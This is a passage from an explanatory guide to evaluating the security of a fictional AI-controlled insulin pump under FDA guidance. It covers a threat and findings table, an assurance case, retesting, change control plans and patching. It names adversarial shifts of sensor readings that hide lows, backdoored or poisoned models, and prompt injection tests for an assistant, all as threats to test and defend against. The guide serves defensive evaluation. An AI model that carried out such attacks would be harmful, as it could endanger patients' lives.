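A better method is to trace each threat through to the harm that could still happen. Similarly, the FDA's 2026 cybersecurity guidance recommends that manufacturers link the threat model, risk assessment, list of software components and test reports, and state a conclusion about residual risk, the risk that remains after all protective measures are in place. These links make it easy to spot a threat that nobody tested or a test that doesn't address any threat.

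### From threats to findings

The table below covers the version of the pump with the retrained model and no language-model assistant. The findings are fictional, like the pump.

| Threat | Control | Test | Finding | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forged sensor messages | The pump checks who sent each reading | Two testers try for four weeks to forge one | The pump accepts none | A better-equipped attacker may succeed later |
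| Small shifts at the sensor | Adversarial training | Search for the worst shifts of up to 10 mg/dL | Insulin continues into 50 of 930 lows | Severe lows, far above the limit |
| Tampered update or model file | Signed updates | Send altered files and invalid signatures | The pump rejects them all | Someone steals the signing key |
| Poisoned data or a backdoor | Traced sources, hashes and scans | Plant 20 known faults | Inspectors find all 20 | They may still miss up to 14% of similar faults |
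| Blocked readings | An alarm, then the programmed rate | Jam the radio all night | Both work, but 6 of 20 people sleep through the alarm | A low with no effective warning |
| Corrupted pump software | A separate cap on insulin | Take control of everything else | The cap holds | Up to 1 extra unit in three hours |

Without an attack, the retrained pump catches 930 lows. With small shifts, it misses 50 of them, a failure rate of 5.4%. The criterion requires a rate below 0.1%, so the pump does not meet it.

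### An assurance case with one failed claim

An assurance case turns the findings into an argument. It starts with one overall claim, divides that into smaller claims, and gives the evidence and assumptions behind each. The FDA's guidance mentions security assurance cases in a footnote and does not ask applicants to write one, but the format makes gaps hard to hide. For the pump, the overall claim is that adults with type 1 diabetes can use it safely enough at home, despite the attacks in its threat model. This depends on six smaller claims:

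1. Nobody within radio range can make the pump accept a forged reading.
2. Interference at the sensor leaves insulin flowing into fewer than 0.1% of lows.
3. Nobody can install a changed model, threshold or program.
4. Nobody planted a fault in the model before release.
5. If readings stop arriving, the patient is no worse off than with an ordinary pump.
6. Whatever else fails, the pump delivers at most 4 units of insulin in any three hours.

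The claim about interference at the sensor is false, so the overall claim fails too. The insulin cap doesn't change this, because when the model misses a low, the patient keeps receiving the programmed 1 unit an hour, or 3 units in three hours, and never reaches the cap.

Small doubts also add up. Suppose an evaluator is 95% sure of each of the six claims. If the doubts are independent, the chance that all six claims are true is 0.95⁶, or about 74%, and in the worst case it is 70%. The evaluator therefore has to be considerably surer of each claim than of all six together.

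A manufacturer that writes its own assurance case tends to look for evidence in its favour, so a reviewer should look for anything that would make each claim false. For claims about updates, for example, the reviewer could ask who can use the signing key and what would happen if that person's laptop were lost or stolen.

### What to do about the failed claim

The manufacturer could fix the model and test again, but a further 54-fold reduction in the failure rate looks unlikely. Retraining has already cut the rate from 14.7% to 5.4%, and the retrained model misses some ordinary lows that the old one detected.

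The manufacturer could restrict who uses the pump. The FDA's 2025 draft accepts that poor performance in one group of patients may narrow a device's intended use. Suppose 41 of the 50 failures came from people who are unusually sensitive to insulin. The remaining patients had 9 failures in 640 lows, which is still 1.4%. Because the manufacturer chose this group after seeing the results, it would also need a new test to confirm the lower rate.

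The manufacturer could accept the risk and give its reasons. It could reasonably argue that an ordinary pump with no prediction would stop insulin for none of the 1,000 lows, while this one stops it for 880 even under attack. However, patients who trust the warning may stop checking their glucose before bed. Some existing pumps already predict lows, so the comparison with an ordinary pump is too generous. The manufacturer would also be abandoning its own limit as soon as the pump failed to meet it.

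Another reason for caution, according to the FDA, is that a weakness a penetration tester can exploit today will probably become easier for attackers to exploit over the life of the device.

Accepting the risk makes more sense for jamming, because no pump can stop someone from blocking its radio, the attacker has to stay nearby, and the patient still has an ordinary pump with an alarm. But relying on the patient to respond to the alarm transfers some of the risk to them. The FDA says manufacturers should do this only when they have assessed the risk and explained it, and it suggests including such tasks in usability tests.

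Refusing release is the last resort. The FDA acknowledges that no device can be completely secure, so some remaining risk does not by itself justify refusal. The case for refusal is strong when an attack is feasible, the harm is severe and nothing else brings the risk within the limit. The manufacturer could also remove the prediction feature and sell an ordinary pump.

Adding a safeguard is a better choice for this pump. Some existing pumps have a second rule that uses only the current reading, and a suitably cautious version of that rule would solve most of this pump's problem.

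The pump receives a reading every five minutes and takes two minutes to stop, so the last reading it can act on may come seven minutes before glucose reaches 70 mg/dL. If glucose falls by at most 2 mg/dL a minute, it is no higher than 84 at that point. An attacker can add 10. The rule therefore has to suspend insulin at any reading up to

70 + (7 × 2) + 10 = 94 mg/dL

If the sensor is otherwise accurate, no pattern of shifts within the attack budget can then keep insulin flowing during a low of this kind, regardless of how the model behaves.

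The drawback is that the pump will pause insulin on many nights when nothing is wrong, because 94 mg/dL is a normal reading. These pauses are fairly safe because they start from a low glucose level. By the earlier calculation, a patient at 94 who misses 1 unit an hour takes about an hour and three quarters to pass 180, and the pump can resume as soon as the reading rises above 94. An attacker could cause extra pauses by lowering the readings, but only while true glucose is 104 or lower.

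The FDA warns that a control for a security risk can create a new safety risk, or the reverse. The evaluator should therefore repeat the tests for high glucose and unnecessary pauses as well as the attacks. The new search should concentrate on lows in which glucose falls faster than 2 mg/dL a minute, because the pump still depends on its model in those cases.

### Why the retest needs new recordings

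The testers need new recordings for the retest because the engineers have seen which of the original 1,000 failed. Suppose the pump's 5.4% failure rate comes from 540 rare patterns of falling glucose, each occurring in one of every 10,000 lows. A test on 930 lows would reveal about 48 of these patterns. If the engineers fixed only those, the pump would have no failures on the old recordings. But it would still fail on about 46 of 930 new lows because of the other 492 patterns.

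Engineers can cause the same problem without training on the test recordings. If they build 20 versions of the model and keep the one with the best test score, they have chosen it partly because of chance results on those recordings. In its draft, the FDA calls this post-hoc adjustment. The agency wants manufacturers to keep test data away from developers and generally to collect it at different clinics from the training data. It suggests that at least three geographically diverse US clinics may be appropriate.

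Test data therefore runs out. Once engineers have studied the device's failures on a set of recordings, they can still use those recordings for training and quick checks, but not for a final test. A manufacturer should collect enough recordings for several tests at the start and have an outside laboratory hold the unused ones. If it has recordings from only a few dozen patients, it may not have enough left for another test after a second failure.

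Suppose the pump's manufacturer does this properly. The testers attack the model and the new rule together on 3,000 fresh lows that the pump would otherwise have caught, and none of the attacks succeeds. They also find no kind of low they can reliably hide, and the pauses on ordinary nights stay within the limit set for them. The claim about interference now holds, and the evaluator can pass the pump with its remaining risks on record.

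### Questions that expose a weak file

A reviewer who wasn't present at the tests has to judge them from documents. Five questions reveal most of the common problems:

| Question | Good evidence | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Did the team fix the criterion before testing? | A dated plan with the limit, sample size and analysis | The limit first appears beside the results |
| Did it test the version it will sell? | Matching hashes, or an explanation of every difference | Unexplained "minor changes" after the test |
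| Who chose the attacks? | Independent testers who knew the defences | The defence's designers chose them all |
| Could developers see the test data? | Recordings from other clinics, held by someone else | The same patients in training and testing |
| Did anyone drop failures? | A record of what happened to every case | Totals that don't add up |

The FDA's draft supports asking most of these questions. It recommends success criteria set in advance, an account of differences between the tested and released models, and a table showing what happened to every person enrolled in a study. A manufacturer that changed its plan or repeated a test should explain why. These recommendations are meant for ordinary performance studies, but they suit attack tests just as well.

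Excluding cases can easily change whether a device passes. Suppose a team reports 3,000 attacks with no failures, but notes in a footnote that it excluded another 60 because of "sensor errors". If the pump kept delivering insulin into a low in just four of those 60, the failure rate is 4 in 3,060, or 0.13%, and the pump fails. These exclusions are especially suspicious because a successful attack on the sensor may look exactly like a sensor error.

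The choice of attacks is harder to check from a file, because even an independent tester may receive a list of attacks from the manufacturer. A reviewer could ask which attacks the testers wanted to try but didn't, and who decided to leave them out.

### What reviewers ask and what the public can see

Hogan Lovells gives no figures for the "dramatic increase" in AI-specific questions that it described, and doesn't report how many applications drew such questions or failed because of them. The topics it lists include how companies manage and control data and who can access personal information. The firm adds that the FDA has questioned products for which it had never previously asked for cybersecurity documents. This suggests that reviewers are looking more closely, but not that they are finding more faults.

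The FDA generally doesn't check a manufacturer's quality system when it reviews a 510(k) application, although it may look at some details if they matter for a device's continued performance. A convincing document could therefore describe a process that the company follows badly.

Manufacturers can also face consequences after release. The recall of more than 64,000 insulin pumps over a wireless flaw is the clearest example for this kind of product. Under US law, a manufacturer also commits a prohibited act if it fails to maintain secure processes or supply required patches.

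The public learns little about attack testing. The FDA's draft recommends that a device's public summary explain how the device uses AI, what type of model it contains, what data the manufacturer used, how certain the predictions are, and how the model will change. The list doesn't include the attacks testers tried or how many succeeded. Mitra and colleagues had already found that most existing summaries contain little information about security risk.

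Manufacturers can reasonably keep some details private, since a full account of a successful attack could help someone repeat it. But the pump's manufacturer could publish that testers shifted readings by up to 10 mg/dL on 3,000 lows and found no failures. That would let doctors compare pumps without showing anyone how to attack them.

### Changes that end a pass

A pass applies to the version that the testers attacked. When something changes, they need to repeat the tests that the change could affect:

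| What changes | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| The model | Evasion tests, proofs, data checks and ordinary missed lows |
| The threshold, preprocessing or second rule | Evasion tests, unnecessary pauses and response times |
| A software library | Vulnerability scans, fuzz tests and a comparison of the model's outputs |
| The sensor | Bench tests of interference and attempts to forge messages |
| The app's assistant, if it has one | Prompt injection tests |

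An assistant would change more often than the rest of the pump. Crowell & Moring notes that a generative AI device can change through its prompts, its safety filters or the way it retrieves documents, even if the model stays the same. Manufacturers may need to monitor the underlying model as well as their own product, according to the National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Taylor reports that the FDA plans to draft guidance on generative AI in fiscal 2027.

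### Planning changes in advance

Normally, a manufacturer needs new permission for a change that could significantly affect safety. Since December 2022, American law has allowed an alternative called a predetermined change control plan. The FDA reviews the plan with the original application, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without applying again. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) sets out what a plan for an AI-enabled device should contain.

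The plan has three parts: a description of the changes, a modification protocol, and an assessment of the benefits and risks. The protocol explains how the manufacturer will develop and test the changes, and sets the pass marks in advance. For the pump, a plan might allow the manufacturer to retrain the model once a year on new recordings without changing its structure or its 12 inputs.

Such a plan could easily leave out attack testing. Because the FDA generally considers this kind of change unlikely to affect cybersecurity, a manufacturer might include pass marks only for accuracy. It could then release new models for years without testing any of them against attacks. The protocol should contain the whole evasion criterion and require fresh test data for each release.

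The pass marks should also be fixed numbers. If the plan instead let the share of lows caught fall by up to one percentage point with each new model, a pump that starts at 93% could be down to 83% after ten updates, all of which had passed. American law avoids a similar problem when a competitor uses the pump as its predicate, by requiring the competitor to compare its device with the version that existed before any changes under the plan.

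If a retrained model fails, the manufacturer can keep the old one. The FDA doesn't count an unused plan as a violation. But releasing the failed model would deviate from the plan, which would generally make the pump illegal to sell. The agency could then seize the product or ask a court to stop its sale.

A plan can also cover models that update automatically. Automatic updates would be a poor choice for the pump, because a new model could start controlling insulin before anyone examined it. Each update would also need an automatic attack test, and someone would have to make sure the test still worked.

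### How quickly patches reach patients

The FDA recommends that manufacturers track at least three measures:

- the percentage of known vulnerabilities that they have patched
- the time from finding a vulnerability to patching it
- the time from releasing a patch to installing it on every device in use, as far as they know

The two times have to be added together. If the pump's manufacturer takes 40 days to write a patch and another 120 days to get it onto every pump, some patients are exposed for 160 days.

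The FDA suggests reporting averages, which can hide the worst case. A company that fixes nine vulnerabilities in 10 days each and one in 400 days has an average of 49 days, which is not very reassuring if the slow one allowed someone to hide low blood sugar. Vulnerabilities that the company never fixes don't affect the average, so the company has to report the percentage patched as well. Some patients will never install an update, so it would be more useful to report what share of pumps have it after 30 and 90 days.

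These measures suit ordinary software flaws better than weaknesses in a model, because engineers may need months to retrain the model and test it. The manufacturer should still count a new way of misleading the pump as a vulnerability from the day someone demonstrates it. Otherwise, the manufacturer's figures could look excellent while the pump's most dangerous weakness remained unfixed.

A company with no earlier products won't have any of these figures when it first applies. The FDA accepts this but recommends that the company plan to collect them.

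### Testing every year or after every new attack

The FDA recommends security testing after release at regular intervals that match the risk, such as every year. A fixed schedule doesn't depend on someone noticing a problem first. But if a new attack is equally likely to appear at any time of year, the next annual test will be six months away on average, and could be almost twelve.

Testing whenever someone publishes a relevant attack is much faster, if the manufacturer is paying attention. Suppose it notices 80% of new attacks and tests each of those within two weeks. If the annual test catches the rest, the average wait is

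(0.8 × 2) + (0.2 × 26) = 6.8 weeks

compared with 26 weeks for annual testing alone. If the manufacturer relied only on published attacks, it would never test for the 20% that it missed. It needs both methods, and it should give a named person the job of watching for new attacks.

A test prompted by a new attack can be small. The testers can start with the old recordings, even though engineers have already studied them. If the attack works there, the pump has a weakness and the manufacturer has to act. If the attack fails, the result is less convincing, and the testers may need fresh recordings before dismissing it. They should also try the attack on every version still in use, because patients who skip updates may have a more vulnerable model.

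The National Academies compared attacks on AI in 2023 with attacks on computer networks in the early 2000s. They expected a period of rapid change, followed by more comprehensive defences and more settled policies. It is risky to assume that the more settled period has arrived, because AI tools speed up attackers' work. For a device that can kill, a year is probably the longest gap between full tests that a manufacturer could easily justify.

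Eventually the manufacturer will stop supporting the pump. The FDA recommends telling users in advance when this will happen and explaining that the risk will probably grow afterwards. A hospital might move an old device to an isolated network, but someone who wears an insulin pump at home can do little except replace it. The manufacturer should therefore give them enough time to get a new one.
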